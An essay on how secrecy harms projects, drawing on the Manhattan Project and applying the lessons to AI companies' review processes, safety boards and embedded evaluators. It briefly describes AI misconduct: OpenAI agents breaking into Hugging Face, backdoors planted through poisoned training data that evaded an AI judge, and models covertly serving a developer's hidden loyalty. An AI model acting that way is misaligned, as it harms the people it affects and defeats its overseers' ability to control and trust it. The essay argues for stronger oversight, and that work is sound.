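Secrecy can be well justified and still do harm. People who see only one part of a project may miss a dangerous mistake, and reviewers may approve the parts of a project they would reject as a whole. Workers cannot refuse to serve a purpose they don't know about. When something goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell who was responsible. The secret projects of AI companies are too recent, and mostly still too secret, to show how much harm secrecy does. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a better test because the Army enforced its secrecy strictly and the government has since declassified much of the record.

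### Groves's case for secrecy

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942. In his memoir he wrote that each member thoroughly understood his own part in the effort, but "that, and nothing more". Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025) takes its title from this passage. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, gives the military reasons for the secrecy. If Germany learned that the Allies wanted atomic weapons, it might speed up its own work or send spies and saboteurs, and the Allies would lose the advantage of surprise.

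According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between Manhattan Project sites without permission from the project's head, General Leslie Groves, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was an exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there had to talk freely to solve difficult problems. In return, he accepted tight controls on outside contact, according to *Scientists and Security*, published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy.

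Secrecy had mixed results in the Manhattan Project. OSTI reports that no German or Japanese spy penetrated the project. Soviet spies did, but the officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 still believed they had prevented any serious espionage, according to Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). Declassified figures in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) also include about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The National Counterintelligence Center attributes most of the leaks to carelessness or ignorance.

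Groves therefore kept the secret from his wartime enemies but not from the Soviet Union. One of the Soviet spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos, where scientists spoke most freely. Stricter rules there might have limited what he could pass on, which supports Groves's position. They might also have delayed the bomb, if Oppenheimer was right about how scientists solve problems.

### Mistakes that nobody is placed to see

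The Manhattan Project separated the explosive kind of uranium from the ordinary kind at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Richard Feynman, then a junior physicist at Los Alamos, recounts in *Los Alamos From Below* that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of the uranium wrong. His colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, against the Army's wishes. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. When he asked whether it would explode, they had no idea that it could.

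The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, so it concluded the plant was safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium. In solution, about a hundredth of that amount could start a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby. When Feynman inspected the plant, he found conditions were worse than Segrè had reported, because boxes of uranium were stacked on both sides of the same wall.

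A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that they could not follow "a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

Fixing this required only a small change to compartmentalisation. The workers had to learn some physics and a few safe distances, but they did not need to know the design of the bomb or the name of a target. AI companies should likewise tell people about the hazards of their own work, whatever else they withhold. But it is hard to know who needs to hear what. The workers at Oak Ridge could not ask about a hazard they had never heard of, and the officers who could have warned them thought they had already ruled it out. Segrè noticed it only because he had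 come about something else.

Feynman's other story is about a group at Los Alamos that ran calculations on punched-card machines. The Army had picked bright young men with engineering ability but told them nothing about what the numbers meant. The group finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the purpose, and the group worked nine times as fast, finishing nine problems in the next three months.

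The explanation was not the only cause of the improvement. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who, by his account, had stopped supervising anybody and was busy making one machine print tables of arctangents. The group also began to run several problems through the machines at once. But some of the improvement did depend on the men understanding the work. They noticed that an error affected only nearby numbers at first, so they could correct a small pack of ten cards while the full pack of fifty kept running. They probably would not have thought of this if they had known only which holes to punch.

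Both stories are Feynman's own recollections, polished for an audience, and he is the hero of each. He also admits to "a very bad memory". A document from the time provides better evidence. In February 1944 the physicist Leo Szilard set out his complaints for Vannevar Bush, the government's chief scientific administrator, in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*. He wrote that from the autumn of 1940 the rules had stopped groups working on uranium from talking freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, while Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium. Szilard's group had made the relevant measurements but did not realise that separated uranium would make a lightweight bomb possible. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, did realise it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

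Szilard was not neutral, since he wanted the restrictions lifted and had lost several technical arguments. He also gave K-25, one of the Oak Ridge plants, at most an even chance of working, and it ran for years. But his story about the small bomb is more believable than his complaints about other people's decisions, because in it he admits an oversight of his own.

### Approving the parts

Suppose the travel site had reviewed its ranking model. The lawyers see a marketing agreement with the hotel chain and approve it, because companies may pay for promotion. The privacy team sees the booking data and approves it, because it contains no names. An engineering manager sees a term called "partner value" in the formula and approves it, because it does not slow the training. Each is right about the part they saw, and the company can truthfully say that it reviewed everything. But nobody has decided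 whether the site should favour the chain in rankings that travellers take to be honest.

According to Szilard, the Manhattan Project had a similar weakness. An executive committee made recommendations on important questions, but three of its members each led one of the scientific projects and had limited knowledge of the other two. The remaining members did not work on uranium full time and had little contact with the scientists. Szilard thought the administrators preferred to give authority to people who "know only what they are told". He described a meeting at which everyone agreed that a particular division of authority might wreck the work in Chicago. Nobody recorded this opinion or told Bush, who learned of it gradually from conversations with individual scientists.

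Congress saw even less. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled that some of the early money came from funds for speeding up military purchases and from a construction surplus. When a committee heard that the Army was moving money around, the committee's leaders told the other members, "This is all right, don't ask any questions."

Limiting what each reviewer reads can be reasonable. No large organisation can have every reviewer read everything, and a privacy lawyer who had to study the training code would probably do both jobs badly. The other members of the committee could rely on their leaders, as colleagues rely on a reviewer who has clearance for a classified contract. This works if the person they rely on understands how the parts fit together and can inspect the work directly. If that person also depends on a summary from the project's managers, the organisation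 has only added another reviewer with a partial view.

### Agreeing to an unknown purpose

Feynman knew before he joined that the work was meant to lead to a bomb, because Robert Wilson, a colleague at Princeton, told him so when inviting him to a meeting that afternoon. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis. After about three minutes he began to worry that Germany would get the bomb first, and he went to the meeting. Wilson had taken a risk by telling him, since Feynman could have refused to join and still known the secret.

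According to the summary of the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview*, the contractor Tennessee Eastman hired Bill Wilcox, a young chemistry graduate, in 1943 for a project it called "Secret, secret, secret!" at a location he did not know. At Oak Ridge he handled uranium but had to call it "Tuballoy", under threat of prison.

Wilcox did agree to something, since he knew that the job was secret and could guess that it had to do with the war. Soldiers accept orders on similar terms, and the project could not have told tens of thousands of recruits the truth and let those who objected go home. But the less an employer reveals, the more possible uses of the work the employee's agreement has to cover. A chemist who was willing to help win the war might have refused to help destroy a city. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who did know the purpose, left the project before it ended, as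 the Nuclear Secrecy Blog mentions. By his own account, written decades later, he left because Germany no longer seemed to be building a bomb.

AI companies can usually tell their employees more than Groves could without giving away much sensitive information. An employer can tell engineers that a customer may use their model to select military targets or to monitor what people write, without naming the customer or the place. People who cannot accept that work can then move to another project. This would not satisfy someone who objects to a particular government, but it is much better than asking people to agree to work on anything.

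Managers may worry that some staff will refuse to work on a project once they know its purpose. Feynman's computing group worked harder after learning the purpose of their work because they approved of it. He remembers them reacting, "We're fighting a war!" Dragonfly's leaders reportedly feared that their colleagues would disapprove. So the argument that openness makes staff more efficient is weakest for the projects where openness is most needed. Losing staff who object also reduces safety, since an employee who refuses to continue gives everyone else a reason to ask why.

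### Who answers for it afterwards

The programmer who typed the hotel bonus into Ines's formula can say he was following a specification, the sales director can say she asked only for "better placement" and left the details to the engineers, and the reviewers can say they never saw the whole. If all three accounts are true, an investigator may find a wrong that no individual knowingly committed.

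Groves would have argued that secrecy can make responsibility clearer. By his account in Isegoria, the principle of keeping authority and responsibility together never changed. He answered for the success of the bomb to the Army's chief of staff, the Secretary of War and the President. If the bomb had failed, everyone would have known whom to blame. A secret project under one powerful head may be easier to judge than an open one run by many committees.

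But people can hold Groves to account only for what they can find out. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he said that he "did not want anything on paper" because paper was a security hazard. In another of the museum's interviews, he recalled not reporting that the project was failing to develop the barrier, a material essential to the K-25 plant. He said he would not have told the Secretary of War "anything about what really counted". Although he benefited from this freedom, he also said that nobody in his superior's position should have let him "go freewheeling".

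Groves's superiors could at least see whether the bomb worked. A hidden directive may never produce such an obvious result. If a booking site's rankings slightly favour one chain, bookings continue, and the site may even make more money. Anyone who later wants to assign responsibility will need records from the time. A company can keep those records secret, in a sealed file that names who gave and who approved each instruction. It is hard to see a security reason for not having such a file, except the one Groves gave, that someone might steal it.

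Before Feynman left for Oak Ridge, Oppenheimer told him that if the right people did not attend his briefing, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they did. Feynman told the colonel much the same thing, that Los Alamos would not be responsible unless the staff were fully informed. A reviewer at an AI company could likewise refuse to sign off on a system whose purpose nobody will explain. If someone writes the refusal down, it puts the responsibility back on whoever is withholding the information.

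### Training very capable AI in secret

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, applied several of these worries to future AI in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every kind of mental work. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030, and that by default only a few internal teams, the leadership and the security staff will know about it for some months.

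Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would leave safety to too few people. A few dozen would have to make the system trustworthy and also judge whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak. Kokotajlo recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. He expects similar arguments about AGI, with more speculation and fewer calculations. He thinks the most likely outcome under these conditions is a system whose makers wrongly believe it has the right goals.

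The ethical argument applies even if the system is safe, because the same few people could use it to gain power over everyone else. They might not plan to, but they could be tempted to, for example if they feared being tried for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard anyway. He proposes that companies keep their models' weights private but publish the capabilities of their best internal systems, let at least ten thousand outside researchers test those systems under close monitoring, and publish the case for believing they are safe. He also wants employees to be free to criticise that case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem.

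An objection to openness is that any of ten thousand researchers could leak something, and some might try distillation. RAND's higher security levels require the kind of internal limits on sharing information that Kokotajlo objects to. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks leaders exaggerate this harm, since China will probably find out through spying. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

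That comparison supports only half of his case. It illustrates how secrecy can keep information from a country's own legislators more effectively than from its rivals, but it does not show that rivals will always find out, because Germany and Japan did not. A smaller AI company may also be worse at spying than Soviet intelligence was, so openness might help it much more than it would help China. Still, a company can publish test results and its reasons for trusting a model while keeping its training methods secret.

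A reader replying to a reposted copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that whoever chooses the system's goals will hold the power, whether or not the public is watching. If the company tells the President, he argued, the power may simply pass to the President. Kokotajlo concedes part of this, since he says the same small group would still make the decisions, only with more people in the discussion. The objection underrates what informed opponents can do before a decision becomes irreversible, but it does show that openness would accomplish little if no one were able to say no.

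So far, companies have not become as closed as Kokotajlo feared. In 2025 he guessed that companies usually announced a new capability about three to nine months after developing it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. Anthropic held back its model Mythos but published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, so internal secrecy is far from complete. He is not very sure of his estimates, and he expects secrecy to increase if one company gets well ahead of the others, which is when outsiders would most need the information.

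Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had found the company becoming more siloed and the direction of its technology harder to shape, Reuters reported in September 2026. Her description fits the reports of OpenAI's tents. But it is one person's impression, given to a project collecting warnings about AI, and Reuters does not report any examples. OpenAI was also growing quickly, and people in a growing company tend to lose touch with other teams and lose influence even without secrecy.

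### How many people should know?

A simple model with invented numbers helps compare the value of telling more people with the risk of a leak. Suppose that *n* people know a system's full objective, that the objective is bad, and that each person independently has a probability *p* of raising an objection that stops it. The chance that none of them does is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. Suppose each person also has a probability *q* of 0.5% of leaking the secret. The chance of at least one leak is then 1−(1−*q*)^*n*, the same arithmetic that Conjecture used.

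| Who knows | Chance of an effective objection | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, *p* = 10% | 41% | 2.5% |
| Fifty people, *p* = 10% | 99.5% | 22% |
| Fifty people chosen for agreement, *p* = 1% | 39% | 22% |
| The first five and one independent reviewer with *p* = 50% | 70% | 3% |

Telling fifty people makes an objection nearly certain but a leak much more likely. If the leader picks fifty people who are likely to agree, the risk of a leak is just as high, and the company is slightly less likely to hear an effective objection than with the original five. Adding the reviewer works better than either option. To get the same 70% chance of an effective objection by adding ordinary colleagues instead, the company would have to tell about seven more people, which would raise the risk of a leak to nearly 6%.

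Most secret projects presumably have nothing wrong with them. Suppose that one in twenty has a bad objective, so that an objection is useful in only one of the twenty projects that could leak. Informing fifty people instead of five is then worthwhile only if stopping a bad objective is worth nearly seven times as much as preventing a leak. Adding the reviewer is worthwhile even if stopping a bad objective is worth only a third as much as preventing a leak. People who think bad objectives are very rare therefore have a reason to oppose telling everyone, but they would need a much stronger reason to refuse one good reviewer.

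The assumption of independence is the least realistic part, and it makes large numbers look like a more reliable protection than they are. Colleagues hear the same briefing, own shares in the same company and notice when others keep quiet. Suppose managers frighten people in half of all companies, so that *p* is 1% there and 19% in the rest. The average is still 10%, but the chance of an effective objection among fifty people falls from 99.5% to 70%, because extra people add little in the frightened companies. Among five people, it falls only from 41% to 35%.

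The errors can also go the other way, since one person who speaks up may encourage others who had the same doubts. Objections and leaks are also connected, although the model treats *p* and *q* as unrelated. An employee whose complaint gets nowhere inside the company may take it to a journalist, so a company that listens could have more objections and fewer leaks.

It also assumes that everyone it counts knows the full objective. Fifty people who each know only a fragment may have almost no chance of objecting to the whole, however brave they are. The reviewer's 50% chance of objecting depends on having the information and being free to use it. If the chief executive can dismiss the reviewer, and the reviewer therefore becomes no more likely to object than anyone else, the chance of stopping a bad objective drops from 70% to 47%.

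## Which internal reviews can stop a hidden objective?

Adding one independent reviewer to a secret project can do more good than telling dozens of extra colleagues, but only if that reviewer sees the objective and can reject it. Companies can arrange this in several ways, from requiring a second engineer to approve each edit to letting safety staff report directly to the board. Ordinary controls on edits will stop most employees who act alone. A project team can approve its own changes, so only someone outside the project can stop the team. Chief executives are the hardest to stop because they can usually grant exceptions to the rules, and OpenAI's former technology chief has testified to something close to this at her company.

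### What each check requires

A model specification helps reviewers only if it is specific enough that a change can contradict it. Almost any bonus would fit a promise by the travel site to "balance the interests of guests and partners", but the chain's bonus would break a promise to rank hotels by how well they suit the guest and to label any placement a hotel has paid for. The company also has to control who may amend the specification, or someone who wants a forbidden change will rewrite the rule first, though they would have to do so in a document that colleagues read.

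Software engineering teams routinely require a second person to approve changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to datasets and to the programs that filter them, and before a new model goes live. The second person has to understand the change and be free to refuse it, which rules out a junior colleague of the person asking. The rule also needs technical enforcement. In May 2025, by xAI's own account, someone changed Grok's prompt without going through the company's review process.

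Training data is the hardest thing for a second person to check. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If a filter catches 99.9% of such material, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, and nobody will find it by reading samples. The models in the experiment were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the calculation assumes that larger models don't need more malicious text.

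Knowing what to look for may not help either. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A second person can therefore approve the data's source, the filter and the stated reason for a change, but can't vouch for everything in the data.

Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping data on write-once storage and recording every change in tamper-proof logs. They want the log to show, for each release, who approved it, what tests the company ran and how it intended the model to behave. The record of intended behavior is especially useful against a hidden directive, because somebody has to put the objective in writing, and a false entry is later evidence of concealment. Nobody whose changes are in the log should be able to edit it. In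 a small company, that may mean paying an outside firm to keep a copy.

These measures have a price. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of them slow people down enough to put companies off adopting them.

A reviewer with access to every compartment can see how the parts of a project fit together. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting up the teams that filter data, so that no single insider understands the whole system, but they admit that this concentrates power in the few people who still understand it. It is safer if at least one of those few has no part in building the model. That reviewer needs technical skill, enough time and protection from dismissal by the people under review. A company may want only two or three such reviewers, since each slightly increases the risk of a leak.

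A safety board can stop a release only if nobody can release anything without its recorded decision. The board itself must also decide what counts as a release, or a project leader can call a new model a minor update. A board that meets only before launch can act too late, because staff may use a model inside the company long before the public gets it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to work inside AI companies as an evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound and applies equally to a board that reviews only finished models.

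Reviewers need a way to reach the company's directors without an executive's permission. Dragonfly's privacy reviewers had a damning report but missed the meeting where they meant to present it. Directors need enough time and technical help to understand what the reviewers tell them, and the authority to overrule the chief executive.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose the travel site had all these checks when its sales director asked for the hotel bonus. The programmer would have to state on a form who wants the change, why, and which part of the specification it serves. If he wrote "better placement for a partner chain, requested by sales", the conflict with the specification would be obvious and the change would probably go no further. But a vague entry such as "ranking adjustment" would send it on to the second engineer.

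She reads the edit itself, so if it names the chain's hotels, she can ask why. A more careful programmer would split the change in two. His first edit adds a general term called "partner value" with a weight of zero, so the rankings don't change. A week later he edits a settings file to raise the weight and load a list of hotel numbers. Neither edit looks remarkable, and if the company requires approval only for code, not settings, nobody else reads the second one.

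The log now contains both edits, with names and times. An investigator could reconstruct the whole scheme from it, but nobody has a reason to investigate yet.

When the company trains and tests the new model, the average score goes up, which is all Ines would see. A better test runs the same thousand searches on the old and new models and lists the hotels whose rankings changed most. If most of the hotels that rose belong to one chain, somebody should ask why, although the cause could be innocent, such as better room photographs.

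The reviewer with access to every compartment can compare this list with the log and the sales contract. In the contract, the company promises the chain better placement. The log contains a term that could produce it, and the test shows that the chain's hotels have moved up. Other people have seen one of these, but only this reviewer is allowed to see all three. The reviewer still has to think of comparing them, so it would help if the company routinely checked new contracts against recent reward changes.

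The safety board knows only what people send it. If the reviewer contributes to the file, the board reads about the bonus and can refuse the release, but if the project's manager writes the whole file, the board may read only that the new model improves customer satisfaction and approve it in ten minutes.

Before launch, and periodically afterwards, someone outside the project compares the live model's digital fingerprint with the approved model's. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could swap the system prompt as well as the model, so the company should check both. The comparison would not catch the hotel bonus, which is already in the approved model.

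If the chief executive tells the safety board to let the release go ahead anyway, the reviewer can write to the directors and enclose a contract, two log entries and a list of hotels. This evidence is much harder to dismiss than an employee's suspicion.

### Who can get past which check

| Check | A lone employee | A project team | A chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Helps a reviewer object | Helps only if an outsider compares changes with it | Weak, since the executive can have it rewritten |
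| Approval by a second person | Usually stops it | Fails if the second person is on the team | Fails if the executive can overrule or replace that person |
| Log the author cannot alter | Deters, and identifies the culprit later | The same | Works only if the executive cannot control the log |
| Reviewer admitted to every compartment | Likely to catch it if the change is visible | The best chance of stopping it early | Works only if the executive cannot dismiss the reviewer |
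| Safety board that can stop release | A late chance to stop it | Stops it if the board hears of it | Fails if the executive can grant exemptions |
| Direct line to the directors | Rarely needed | A last resort | The main internal check, if the directors will act |

These judgments are based on who controls each check, not on measured rates of success. They also assume that the people involved are separate. If a company lets an AI agent act as the second approver, and the employee who wrote the change also instructs the agent, only one person has approved the change.

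A chief executive might defeat most of these checks without breaking a rule, by appointing a friendly reviewer, declaring a project exempt or redefining what counts as a release. The directors could make this harder by requiring their consent before anyone dismisses the reviewer. They could also require that every exemption be logged and reported to them within a few days, with the reason and the name of the person who granted it. The chief executive could still make exceptions in an emergency, but could not keep them secret from the directors.

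### OpenAI's safety board and its directors

OpenAI has a Deployment Safety Board that evaluates models before release. Testimony at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California, described how people bypassed the board.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that chief executive Sam Altman had falsely told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Earlier press accounts identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023.

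If Murati is right, Altman only had to report that the lawyers had granted an exemption, without overruling the safety board or hiding the model from her. This would be much harder under a rule that an exemption counts only if the lawyer who grants it writes directly to the safety board.

Her evidence is stronger because she gave it under oath and was senior enough to know how the review worked. But it is her account of what Altman told her, and she was not a neutral observer, since the directors had made her interim chief executive when they removed him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her complaint that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". That might describe deliberate deception or a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. Altman may also have misunderstood the lawyers.

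Altman presented the lawsuit as part of a struggle for control, testifying that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). His testimony is a reason to distrust Musk's motives, but it does not bear on what Altman told Murati. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Musk had accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati about a safety review.

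Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI policy researcher, testified that OpenAI's partner Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). A safety board's veto does little if a partner already has the model and can release it first. The agreement with the partner therefore also has to require the board's approval before release.

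TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Even if that is true, it does not rebut her evidence about the missed review.

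In 2023, the directors publicly complained that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman disagreed with her recollection. He said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, based on a model that had been available for months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

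The OpenAI dispute is a fair test of the direct line to the directors, though nobody in it has shown that the company gave a model a hidden objective. The results are discouraging. If Toner is right, the directors depended on Altman, the chief executive, for information about the safety reviews that were supposed to constrain him. They had the legal power to dismiss him and used it, but they could not keep him out once most of the staff had threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

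### Publishing the specification and the prompt

A company can get far more people to check its objectives by publishing them. This worked in February 2025, when users found the line in Grok's prompt that protected Musk and Donald Trump. But readers can spot a departure from the published objectives only if the text is complete and the company uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge gaps in their public texts, and readers could not tell from Grok's published prompt why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions.

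A public document can also be accurate but less informative than the private version, as with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible.

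METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

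Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, and nothing suggests that the company was hiding an objective, but outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to the limit until somebody compared the versions. A specification needs the same kind of comparison. An independent person should be able to read the internal text and the instructions given to training staff, then tell the public whether they add any objective missing from the published version. This is easier for a prompt, because the company can publish a fingerprint of the text and let an auditor check it against the live product.

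Publication is one of the few checks that can embarrass a chief executive. One who wants a secret objective must either change the published text or leave in place a promise that the company is breaking. Leaving the promise in place can be safe for a long time if nobody can inspect the model, but any employee who discovers the objective can compare it with a clear public statement.

### Evaluators from outside the company

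In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

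The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's terms, under which each company is to control and monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that those controls work, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each company is also to appoint an independent committee of directors that receives reports from all of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The published terms also do not guarantee the auditor access to reward formulas or change histories.

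The companies' undertaking to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" has a more basic gap, because a model that secretly serves a company's chief executive does behave as somebody intended. An auditor could catch this only by comparing the model with an objective that the company had stated independently of the chief executive. The committee of directors is probably more useful here, because it could hear from auditors and internal teams without relying on the chief executive's summary.

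Illinois is due to require companies by law to undergo audits from 2028. These audits could catch a hidden directive if auditors are allowed to examine the prompts, rewards and logs, but an auditor who reads only the company's safety procedures would probably miss it.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than the accord. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Reuters describes the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and can use internal systems roughly as its own risk-assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may question these in public.

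METR can therefore presumably see objectives and change histories to the extent that the risk-assessment teams can. Its access excludes model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material. Excluding architecture is a reasonable way to protect a technique and should seldom hide an objective. Excluding customer data could prevent METR from discovering a hidden purpose, since the evidence may lie in how a customer uses the model. Excluding legally privileged material could have a similar effect if executives discussed a sensitive contract mainly with their lawyers.

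Other evaluators have weaker positions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they review, but a valuable partnership can create much the same incentive.

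A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company may want to redact. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It allowed them to disclose the removals and describe which important evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster.

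That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but it would not justify withholding a finding that a model favours someone.

OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the work as an independent evaluation of the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. According to details quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may receive source code, training data, saved copies of models and monitoring systems, depending on what their evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but says the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord.

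Apollo has the access most likely to expose a hidden directive. It has six people at OpenAI for four months, who are due to see selected models, relevant training data and part of the change history, in the form of records of interventions in training. But Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model with a loyalty planted by a senior developer would be carrying out that developer's intentions, and Apollo might find the loyalty only if the model also behaved suspiciously in other ways. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using a sample of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It can set its own priorities within that run, but an objective introduced elsewhere would be outside its scope.

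Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. It can also take complaints directly to that committee, whereas Dragonfly's reviewers had no such way to bypass the executives. Goodfire will study the models' internals, but mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

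Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of the process. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Transluce published support much of the criticism. The article also describes an earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months should allow a more careful search, though a change history may contain millions of entries.

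OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is standard good practice for accidental security flaws, but if the problem is a deliberate objective, the delay could give the person responsible time to remove the evidence. Assessors should therefore secure a copy of the relevant logs before they report anything.

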